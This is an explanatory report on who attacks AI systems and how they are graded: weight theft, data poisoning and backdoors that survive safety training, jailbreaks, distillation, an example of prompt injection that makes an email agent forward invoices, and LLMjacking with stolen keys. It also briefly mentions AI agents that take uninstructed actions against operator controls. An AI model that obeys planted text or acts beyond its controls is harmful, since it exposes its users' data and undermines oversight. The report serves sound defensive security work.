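# Who attacks AI systems, how skilled they are, and what a shortage of defenders changes

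## What attackers want from AI systems, and who defends them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained model and everything needed to build and run it: data, software, computers, user accounts and the know-how of its developers. Each part is valuable to someone. A rival may want to copy the model, a fraudster may want to use it at another customer's expense, and a foreign intelligence service may want to change how it behaves. Security specialists use the term threat actor for any person, group, company or state that attacks or may attack a system. An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to a protected asset, such as logging in with a stolen password.

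Security professionals usually classify damage by whether it harms confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) or availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each: the theft of a model, a hidden trigger inside a model, and a flood of traffic that knocks a data centre offline. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds misuse for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In misuse, the attacker gets an answer that the owner meant the model to refuse, without stealing or breaking anything.

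Some attackers target AI systems, for example by stealing a model from its developer, while others use AI to attack something else, as when a chatbot writes the email that tricks a hospital clerk out of a password. The hospital may own no AI at all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A tool's uplift is how much more an attacker or defender achieves with it than without it. For example, a beginner gets a lot of uplift from a tool that cuts the time needed to make a fake login page from a week to an hour. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, separates the two kinds of attack, with one part on securing AI systems, one on thwarting attackers who use AI and one on defenders' own use of AI. The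 parts overlap, since an attacker may use an AI tool to find a vulnerability in an AI company's server.

AI systems can cause trouble without an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* covers October 2026 guidance from US agencies on cases where an AI system takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. If the system acted on text planted by an attacker, the agencies count the action as instructed, and the case remains an attack.

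### The parts worth attacking

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarises a study that the security firm's chief executive wrote with the US research organisation RAND, says they "encode the core intelligence of an AI". A thief with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the thief also avoids having to do the research behind it. The thief can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and no provider is monitoring the thief's use or able to close the account. An attacker who can write to the weight files can alter the model that every customer uses.

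Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build, such as a new way of cleaning training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, and one who lacks them may have to sell it. For a well-equipped rival, an insight may be worth more than any single model because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between answers to train a model further. Anyone who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have gained a lasting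 advantage in building models, though not a model itself. Insights are also harder to protect than weights, because some take only a few sentences to explain and an employee can reveal one in conversation at a party.

Attackers can change how a model behaves without access to its weights by placing material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers scrape much of this data from the public internet, where other people control the content. An attacker might, for instance, buy a web domain that a published dataset links to and replace the pages there. The aim is often a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a certain word or phrase appears and then makes it do something the attacker chose, such as suggesting insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion and distinguish it from sabotage, which only makes a model worse and is fairly easy to catch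 with ordinary performance tests.

Even a huge training set may not dilute poisoned data enough to make it harmless. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, so the experiment suggests a risk to them but does not show that the same attack would work. Training data can also leak. By questioning a model, an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the set came from patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis.

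Most customers never see a model's weights or training data. They send requests through a paid online interface. An attacker can sign up like anyone else and try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's restrictions, for example by presenting a forbidden request as role play.

An attacker can also collect a model's answers. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is not improper in itself, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the ordinary ways to cut a model's running costs. It becomes a distillation campaign when someone gathers answers in bulk, against the provider's terms, to train another model, as when a company sends hundreds of thousands of programming questions through false accounts. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the copier can gain skill in reasoning,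 coding and acting on a user's behalf without the full cost of developing it. A US official warned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that queries cannot recover a model exactly, though a rival who only wants similar performance doesn't need an exact copy.

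An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, to finish a task. The model receives its instructions and the material to work on through the same channel, so it can treat text in a web page or an email as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker could email a manager whose agent sorts the mail, and include a line telling the agent to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The agent may do it, even though the attacker has no password and has never spoken to the manager. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the text comes from a third party rather than the user, who is often the victim.

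An agent's permissions limit what an attacker can gain by controlling it. If the agent has a mailbox, the attacker can obtain the correspondence in it, and if the agent can execute code, it may run the attacker's program inside the victim's network. Attackers can also disable the service by planting text that gives the model a long, pointless task to do before it answers, or that tells the model it is not allowed to use its search tool.

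Some attackers want only an account key, the long string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others, and their requests appear under the owner's name. Thieves want computing power for much the same reason. An intruder on a developer's specialised chips can run models or mine cryptocurrency, and one who shuts the machines down stops both training and service. Several firms may have to cooperate to prevent this. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* summarises a draft in which NIST treats the security of AI data centres as a duty shared by the building's operator, its tenants and the models' owners.

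AI systems run on ordinary software, much of it open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code. An AI system inherits the flaws of every package it depends on. The most valuable flaws to an attacker are zero-days, which the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed. If an attacker finds one in a program that many companies use to serve their models, all of those companies are exposed until a fix exists, however promptly they install updates. An attacker can also slip malicious code into a popular package and wait for developers to download it.

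Developers also download finished models, and the usual scanners help less with these. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor in a downloaded model survived fine-tuning by its new owner, and other research in which a backdoor survived additional safety training.

### Who attacks, and why

RAND grades attack operations on a five-step scale of operational capacity, but attackers are easier to introduce by motive. Opportunists take whatever is unprotected, for money or amusement, and seldom care whose system it is. Organised criminals run theft, extortion and resale as a business. Insiders misuse the legitimate access their jobs give them out of greed, grievance or loyalty to someone else, as when an engineer copies design documents to a private account before joining a competitor. Rival companies want to catch up with a competitor's technology without paying for the research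 behind it. States want military, economic and intelligence advantages, and they can wait years for them.

These groups overlap, since a state may recruit an insider and a criminal may sell to a rival. An employee who accidentally reveals sensitive information at a conference is not an insider in this sense, because there is no misuse, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such disclosures among the major risks. Banerjee and Aarne also include terrorist organisations, and AI agents with aims of their own, among those who might tamper with a model. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* that AI systems become more attractive targets as they grow more capable and as organisations connect them to more of their important work, which is a reason to expect more interest from all these groups.

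### Who does the defending

Security engineers design and build the protections, for example by requiring a colleague's approval before any employee can copy the model's weights. Analysts watch alerts from monitoring software and decide whether a login at three in the morning comes from an intruder or a researcher working late. Incident responders shut out attackers who have got in, determine what they accessed or changed, and restore the service. Testers attack a system at its owner's invitation to find flaws before real attackers do, which is called red teaming. Machine-learning engineers build and train the model, so they know what went into it and how it normally behaves. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

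A conventional security team can protect the servers that hold the weights with methods it already knows, but it has far less knowledge to draw on when protecting the model itself. Security tools can flag a malicious change in a program's code, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, but the effect of poisoned data is spread through the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. Only someone who understands training will know where to look. Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) highlights safeguards from NIST's draft profile that include checks on where data came from and protection against inputs designed to mislead a model. Network specialists have not routinely done either.

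The same difficulty arises after an attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is concerned that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. NIST plans guidance that also covers training data, models, agents and the supply chain, and few responders are likely to have practised with all of these.

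Machine-learning expertise is not enough either. An engineer may know why a model falls for planted text and still leave an account key in a public code repository. Defending the email agent takes both kinds of knowledge. No current defence stops every prompt injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed. A machine-learning engineer can test how often the model obeys planted text, and a security engineer can make sure the agent has no permission to send mail outside the company. This takes two specialists several days, whereas the attacker's line of text takes almost no effort to write. The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it.

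### Missing skills and missing staff

A defending organisation can lack skills or staff, and the two problems are easy to confuse. A skills gap is the difference between what a security team needs to know and what it knows. A headcount shortage is the difference between the number of security staff an organisation wants and the number it employs. A bank that has filled all ten of its security posts still has a skills gap if nobody there knows how to test a chatbot for prompt injection. An AI developer whose four analysts know their work thoroughly but cannot cover nights and weekends has a headcount shortage.

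Training its existing staff may solve the bank's problem, but hiring an eleventh person will not unless that person has the missing skill. The developer needs more people, because training will not put somebody at the desk on a Sunday. Workforce figures that count only vacancies would therefore include the developer's shortage but miss the bank's.

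## How attackers are graded by skill and resources

A company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know what kind of attacker to prepare for, and words such as "skilled" tell it little. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some name "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining either term. By "well-resourced", one company may mean a criminal gang and another a government. The policy of the developer Magic is more specific, describing someone as able as a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million worth of computing power.

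### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND (2024) proposed a common scale with five levels of operational capacity (OC) in its study of how to protect model weights. Each definition describes roughly the most capable operation that belongs at that level. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 and applied them to the theft of algorithmic insights.

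| Level | People | Expertise | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target |
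| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target (insiders have much less skill and money, but significant access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
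| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

Human intelligence means getting information from people, for example by bribing an employee. Infrastructure includes the servers attackers work from and the software they use to control other people's machines.

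The budget per person rises unevenly, from $1,000 at OC1 to $10,000 at OC2, $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. An OC4 operation is stronger than an OC3 operation because it has ten times as many people, a wider mix of professions and the support of a state. A government can order a telephone company to hand over a target's calls, and its hackers need not fear arrest at home, advantages that a criminal gang could not easily buy with another million dollars.

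RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and each level includes the capabilities of those below it. A company that expects an attack by thirty people has to choose the closest level and adjust its defences from there. The names of the levels are only examples, and where a name conflicts with its definition, RAND uses the definition. The numbers come from expert judgement rather than measurement, so it would be a mistake to argue over whether an operation with a $12,000 budget is OC2 or OC3.

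### Operations rather than attackers

RAND grades each operation separately, so the same attackers can appear at several levels. It places capable hacker groups in OC2 when they make untargeted or low-priority attacks. Suppose a gang of ten experienced criminals spends a weekend scanning the internet for servers without passwords. That operation is OC2 at most. If the gang then spends four months and several hundred thousand dollars trying to break into one AI developer, that operation is OC3. Sending the same simple attack to everyone counts as OC1, even when an experienced hacker does it.

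States also operate at more than one level. Under RAND's definitions, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most highly. A developer that traces a suspicious login to a foreign intelligence agency knows who is interested in it, but not how much effort the agency is making. The level could also rise later without any change in the agency, for instance if the developer trains a model that the agency badly wants.

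Attackers with a low grade can still pose a high risk, because cheap operations are the easiest to repeat. If each of 200 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. RAND gives a similar warning about its feasibility scores, which are expert estimates of how likely a single operation is to carry out a given attack.

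### Why RAND chose a single scale

Attackers differ in money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and the access they already have, and RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies these differences. It uses one mainly because AI companies and policymakers want security to increase in steps as models become more capable, and each step needs a matching level of attacker. RAND therefore pairs each operational capacity with the security level of the same number.

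RAND also wanted companies and governments to be able to compare their assumptions. General security frameworks increasingly leave each organisation to define its own requirements, which RAND warns can lead to very different ideas of adequate security. It considers this reasonable where a company is mainly responsible for its own finances, but a bigger problem where the theft of a model could endanger the public. The scale has had some success as a shared vocabulary. Zhang quotes a 2025 Google DeepMind policy that uses "RAND OC3 groups" as a reference point for the threat of model theft.

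The simplification loses information, however. A defender who knows that an operation is OC3 has a rough idea of how much protection they need, but much less idea of what kind.

### Schemes with separate measures

Security teams also need to describe attackers to one another, and many use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), published by the standards body OASIS, defines it as a machine-readable language for exchanging information about cyber threats. Analysts can use it to rate a threat actor's sophistication at one of seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator or strategic.

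Section 6.11 of the STIX standard, *Threat Actor Sophistication*, uses "none" for a complete novice and "strategic" for an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities, for example by having a weakness built into a product before the victim buys it. Zhang summarises the progression as running from people who use tools they do not understand, through those who set up their own ways of working, to those who find and exploit unknown flaws. In an older version of the list, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, innovators are the people largely responsible for discovering zero-days and developing new attack techniques.

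STIX has a separate list for resources, since a brilliant attacker may have very little money and a barely competent one may have the resources of an organised crime ring. A third list covers the type of actor, such as competitor, crime syndicate, disgruntled insider or nation state, and an analyst can apply more than one type to the same attacker. STIX is therefore good for recording unusual combinations, but it is less useful for planning defences because its sophistication levels do not specify a headcount, a budget or a length of time. Zhang regards these levels mainly as labels for sharing intelligence rather than as a scale for analysis.

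Zhang's own scheme, a master's project at Tsinghua University, has six attributes with four or five tiers each. It is for developers who plan to publish a model's weights and want to say in advance which potential misusers they have tested for.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs its own copy of a model. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models. Expert: alters model weights. Pioneer: changes what the field thinks possible |
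| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: lacks relevant knowledge. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow instructions. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: works and solves problems independently. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person or a cluster of two to four. Group: about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader. Specialised: 12 to 30 with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
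| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted or institutional access. Dedicated: purpose-built resources under the actor's own control. Extensive: large facilities that can sustain long operations |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000. Low: $1,000 to $50,000. Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million. High: $1 million to $10 million. Substantial: over $10 million |
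| Time horizon | Impulsive: under 24 hours. Expedient: a day to a week. Deliberate: a week to a month. Sustained: one to six months. Enduring: over six months |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models. Zhang studies people who misuse a model to attack others, so knowing how to break into a network counts as prior domain knowledge. Anyone who applies the scheme to attackers of AI companies needs to distinguish the two, because an expert hacker may know little about training models.

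The tiers for money and time are based on some data, but little of it concerns attacks on AI companies. For money, Zhang drew on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, and on cases such as the campaigns of the ransomware group Conti, which fall in the $1 million to $10 million tier. For time, Zhang combined data on how long terrorists spent planning with figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before they were detected. The median stay in 2025 was 14 days, and about one intrusion in eight lasted more than six months. Mandiant's figures exclude the time attackers spend preparing and any intruders who were never found. Zhang treats both sources as rough proxies.

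One of Zhang's worked profiles is a criminal group of five people who want a quick profit. The group scores "advanced" on technical sophistication, "aware" on domain knowledge, "group" on organisation, "dedicated" on infrastructure, "moderate" on money and "expedient" on time. An evaluator can see from these scores that the group has money and tools but lacks detailed knowledge of its targets, which is where an AI model might help most. The group is hard to place on RAND's scale because it has more people and money than OC2 allows but plans to finish within a week, which is closer to OC1. Zhang's tiers also require judgement, since the group scores "dedicated" on infrastructure that it rents, although the definition requires the actor to own and control it.

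More detail also means more cases to prepare for. Five attributes with five tiers each and a sixth with four allow 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles. An evaluator can choose the two or three profiles that matter for a particular test, but no company could design a separate security programme for every profile.

### Scoring the attack

Product testers often start with the attack and work out what kind of attacker it would take. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, has a testing manual called the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). When evaluators find a possible attack, they add up points for five things it would require: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. The total, called the attack potential, is higher for harder attacks. It falls into one of five categories, which FMV,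 a Swedish government agency, lists as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how to score attacks on devices such as smart meters and hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which companies keep encryption keys. Suppose a tester works out a key by measuring how much power a module uses while it encrypts data. The attack gets points for the weeks of measurement, the tester's specialist training, the laboratory instruments and the difficulty of getting enough time alone with the module. It would get more if the tester had also needed the manufacturer's confidential design drawings. Because the points are added together, an attack that takes months with ordinary equipment can fall into the same category as one that takes a week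 with an expensive custom-built machine.

The categories limit what a certificate covers. In FMV's example, an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation tests whether a product can resist attackers with Basic potential. If the evaluator finds a flaw that only an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit, they report it as a remaining vulnerability. The evaluation does not cover attacks that require Moderate potential or more. RAND's pairing of attackers and security levels is similar, because a system built to stop OC2 operations comes with no assurance about OC3.

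The Common Criteria method suits a device that a laboratory can test. An AI company is harder to score because its software changes daily and an attacker may get in through a contractor's laptop or by talking to an engineer.

### Three attackers who are hard to grade

RAND puts insiders in OC3, together with gangs of ten experienced professionals, even though an employee who can open the weight files may know nothing about hacking. It groups them because it judges that robust protection against either takes a comparable level of investment. Some defences work against both. If copying the weights requires a second person's approval, a dishonest researcher cannot steal them alone, and neither can a gang that has stolen the researcher's password. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices.

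Other defences help against only insiders or only criminal gangs. Background checks on staff don't stop a remote gang, and installing software updates promptly does little against somebody with a valid login. RAND's recommendations for this level therefore include measures against both, and a company that adopts only one set has not reached the level. The grouping can also make OC3 look stronger than any one attacker, because RAND scored each type of attack by whichever member of the group was best at it. Together, the scores suggest somebody with an insider's access and a syndicate's skill. Such an attacker can exist, for example when a gang bribes an employee, but most insiders and gangs have only one of the two.

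The label "insider" also covers very different amounts of access. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, who can do far more damage than a receptionist with a pass to the building. STIX would record both as insiders of minimal sophistication. Zhang's scheme can account for the access itself by counting an insider position as privileged infrastructure, which suggests that defenders should check what each employee's account can open.

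Attackers who have money but little skill are also hard to grade. A fraudster with $800,000 and no technical training could hire ten experienced hackers for several months. That operation would be OC3, because RAND grades everyone who takes part, not only the person paying. If the fraudster instead bought a powerful program and ran it alone, the budget would fit OC3 but the headcount and expertise would fit OC1. The program may work well until something unexpected happens, such as an alert that locks the stolen account, and the fraudster won't know what to do. STIX would show high resources and little skill, which describes this attacker better than any single OC level.

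RAND's scale fits least well when the attacker is a rival AI company that runs a distillation campaign and never breaks into anything. The scale ought to cover this case, because RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model. The rival may have hundreds of expert employees and far more money than an OC4 operation, so its headcount and budget resemble an intelligence agency's. But its experts know machine learning rather than intrusion, so it may know no more about hacking than an amateur, and it may have no attack infrastructure or state support.

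Zhang's attributes would rate these qualities separately. The rival company would be near the top for money, organisation and skill with models, and possibly near the bottom for knowledge of cyberattacks. It also fits well with OASIS's definition of a competitor, an organisation that usually copies a rival's business or technical data to improve its own position. Stronger security on the servers holding the weights will not stop this company, so the provider has to look at what its paying customers are doing.

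### What one more attack costs a state

Security specialists often estimate the difficulty of an attack by its price. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run programs on a victim's computer through the Chrome browser. That may be right for a newcomer starting from nothing, but it is misleading for a state that has already paid for the method, and for the servers and trained staff needed to use it, and can reuse them all. The relevant figure for such an attacker is the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more attack.

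Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* each time it is used, and the attacker uses it *n* times. The total cost is *F* + *nm*, and the average cost per attack is *F*/*n* + *m*, but once the attack is developed, each further use costs only *m*. With RAND's $500,000 for *F*, and invented figures of $10,000 for *m* and 20 for *n*, the average is $35,000 and the next attack costs $10,000. A newcomer who wants to attack once has to pay $510,000. If the stolen data is worth $100,000 to either attacker, stealing it is worthwhile only for the state, which has already developed the attack.

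The budgets in RAND's table cover spending on a specific operation, and the infrastructure an attacker already has is listed separately, so the $10 million at OC4 is not the cost of becoming an OC4 attacker. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. RAND also cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which would give them many chances to reuse what they had built.

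Reuse has limits, because every attack gives somebody a chance to notice the flaw and report it. Once the vendor fixes the flaw and customers install the fix, the attacker has to pay for a new one. A state may therefore save its best tools for its most important targets, even when using them would take almost no staff time. Defenders can raise the attacker's costs by finding and reporting flaws sooner. If the attack in the example stops working after two uses instead of 20, its average cost rises from $35,000 to $260,000.

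## Opportunistic criminals: stolen keys and exposed servers

Opportunists cannot afford to develop the tools that a state reuses against many targets. They look for access that somebody has left exposed, which in AI systems usually means an account key or a server without a password. Their best-documented crime is LLMjacking, which is taking over someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots.

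The security firm Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Its report *LLMjacking* described intruders who broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They found cloud account credentials there and used them to target ten AI services. The flaw they exploited has a catalogue number from 2021, so installing an update about three years old would have kept them out.

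Most of the thefts fit OC1 or OC2, the two lowest levels on RAND's scale. This is a judgement, since nobody has officially placed these cases on the scale.

### How thieves find and test a key

Developers sometimes leave keys in code that they publish on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In November 2026, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant published an investigation of LLMjacking. One group it covered collected keys from GitHub and tested each with a request too small to trigger the victim's alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Searching public pages and running a short script is OC1 work. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Google's recommendations include automatically scanning code for exposed keys and regularly replacing the keys in use.

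Other keys come from infected computers. An infostealer is a malicious program that copies passwords, keys and browser data and sends them to its operator. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity-security company Okta, examines data from 5,871 infected machines that somebody released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away batches like this to attract paying subscribers. One victim had downloaded a video game with an infostealer hidden inside.

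The researchers found 24 AI keys that still worked. They also found thousands of session tokens, the data that keeps a browser signed in. A thief who loads a stolen token into another browser can often skip the password and the second login step.

Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on whether Google's tokens count as AI-related. Those were on 4,144 machines, and the same token covers all of Google's services, including email. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, or about 7 per cent, and 164 of the 561 tokens had not yet expired. Even an unexpired token may fail if the owner has logged out or the provider notices an unfamiliar device.

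Writing an infostealer takes some skill, but finding AI accounts in the data it steals does not, because criminals sell programs that do it. A key's owner can limit the damage from theft by capping the charges on the key and accepting requests only from the company's own network addresses.

Some thieves have to do more work after they get in. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term access key to a company's cloud account, but the account could not use AI models. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the provider's requirements for model access. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the provider's rate limit slowed them down. This required knowing the cloud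 platform well, which suggests OC2. A key that expired after a few hours would have given the attacker much less time, and tighter permissions could have stopped the attack.

In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been off. A company that has never used a language model can therefore receive a large bill for one. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious security incident.

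### Resale, and the end of a stolen key

Thieves who have more access than they can use need buyers for it. Google uses the term "LLM mixers" for services that pool stolen keys and send each subscriber's requests through one of them. When an owner cancels a key, the mixer can switch to another. The people who run the mixers are often not the ones who steal the keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one investigation in which two separate groups worked together.

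One mixer, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night could make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. Jet Night has told its subscribers about several outages, which probably happened because victims found the intrusions and cancelled their keys.

Resellers delay that moment in two ways. The older one is to keep each theft small. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a service that spread its customers' requests over 55 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, so no single account showed an alarming rise. The other is to use up an account before its owner can react. TechRadar quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud while watching the victim's billing page to see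 how much the theft had cost.

A spending limit stops the fast method, but the slow one may never reach the limit. Crystal Morin of Sysdig similarly says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that heavy automated use produces a visible spike, while a modest user might go unseen. To catch the modest user, somebody has to check which programs and places the requests come from.

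### Who pays, and why the loss exceeds the income

Providers charge for the amount of text a model processes. The victim pays full price for every stolen request, and the thief resells it for less. If the thief's discount is *d*, the victim loses 1/(1 − *d*) dollars for every dollar the thief earns. Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60 per cent in one campaign, which means a loss of about $1.70 to $2.50 per dollar earned. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, gives discounts of up to 97 per cent. At 97 per cent, the victim loses about $33 for every dollar the thief earns.

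Unlimited plans can make the difference much larger, because subscribers pay the same however much they use. One attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that a cheap service called Poison Claude had 872 active users at the time of the research. If Jet Night had the same number, it would take in about $52,000 a month, roughly a nineteenth of the victim's bill.

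A thief with a stolen key has no reason to limit its use, because each extra request costs the thief almost nothing and the owner may cancel the key at any moment. Some attackers generate AI activity to cause the victim a financial loss, which CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting.

The largest bills may not be typical. Okta lists three recent bills, of $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. The last may be the Jet Night case again, since neither Okta nor Google names the victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google has seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. TechRadar claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but even at the Jet Night attacker's average rate, $100,000 would take about 48 minutes. Final losses may be smaller than these charges, because a provider may agree to cancel part of a fraudulent bill.

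Sometimes the provider pays for the resold access from the start. Poison Claude's operators say openly that they collect accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service offers new customers, and charge users 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. This takes patience and a supply of false identities but no hacking. Stricter checks on new accounts, which Okta both recommends and sells, would make the scheme less profitable.

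Besides criminals planning attacks, buyers include people who want to save money and people in China, who often cannot get direct access to the leading US models. The reseller can read everything buyers send and may sell it, or may secretly substitute a cheaper model.

Demand for AI accounts appears to be growing. SecurityBrief reports that Google found average underground prices for them more than doubled in 2026. Part of the rise could come from a larger share of company accounts on sale, since Google's Jamie Collier told journalists that criminals pay little for an individual's account and considerably more for a company's.

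### Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives a closer view of how such a business divides its work. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it sued ten unidentified people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four alleged developers of the group's tools, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are Microsoft's claims in a civil lawsuit.

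Microsoft alleges that the group took keys that customers had exposed in public sources. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers: creators who wrote the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who produced the content, which included sexual images of people who had not consented. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme*, explains that the users connected to Microsoft through a relay server, which imitated a legitimate program's requests and attached a stolen key to each.

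The creators needed at least OC2 skill to work out how undocumented parts of Microsoft's service behaved and how to get around its safeguards, while their users only had to pay and type a request. A few capable people can therefore supply many users who could not have carried out any part of the attack themselves. The most basic defence would have been for Microsoft's customers to keep their keys off public pages and replace any that had appeared there.

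### Servers that need no key

Attackers don't need a stolen key to use a server that doesn't require one. Ollama is a free program for running downloadable models on your own computer. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* points out that Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but that a simple change of settings opens it to the whole internet.

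The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, including those seen only briefly. Arghire (2026), in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, reports that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity, which is probably a better guide to how many an attacker could rely on.

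SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48 per cent of these servers have models that can use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An outsider may be able to use those tools as well as get free answers.

Finding an open server takes only OC1 skill, because public search engines list devices connected to the internet. Keeping Ollama's default setting, using a firewall, or adding a login page would each prevent the exposure.

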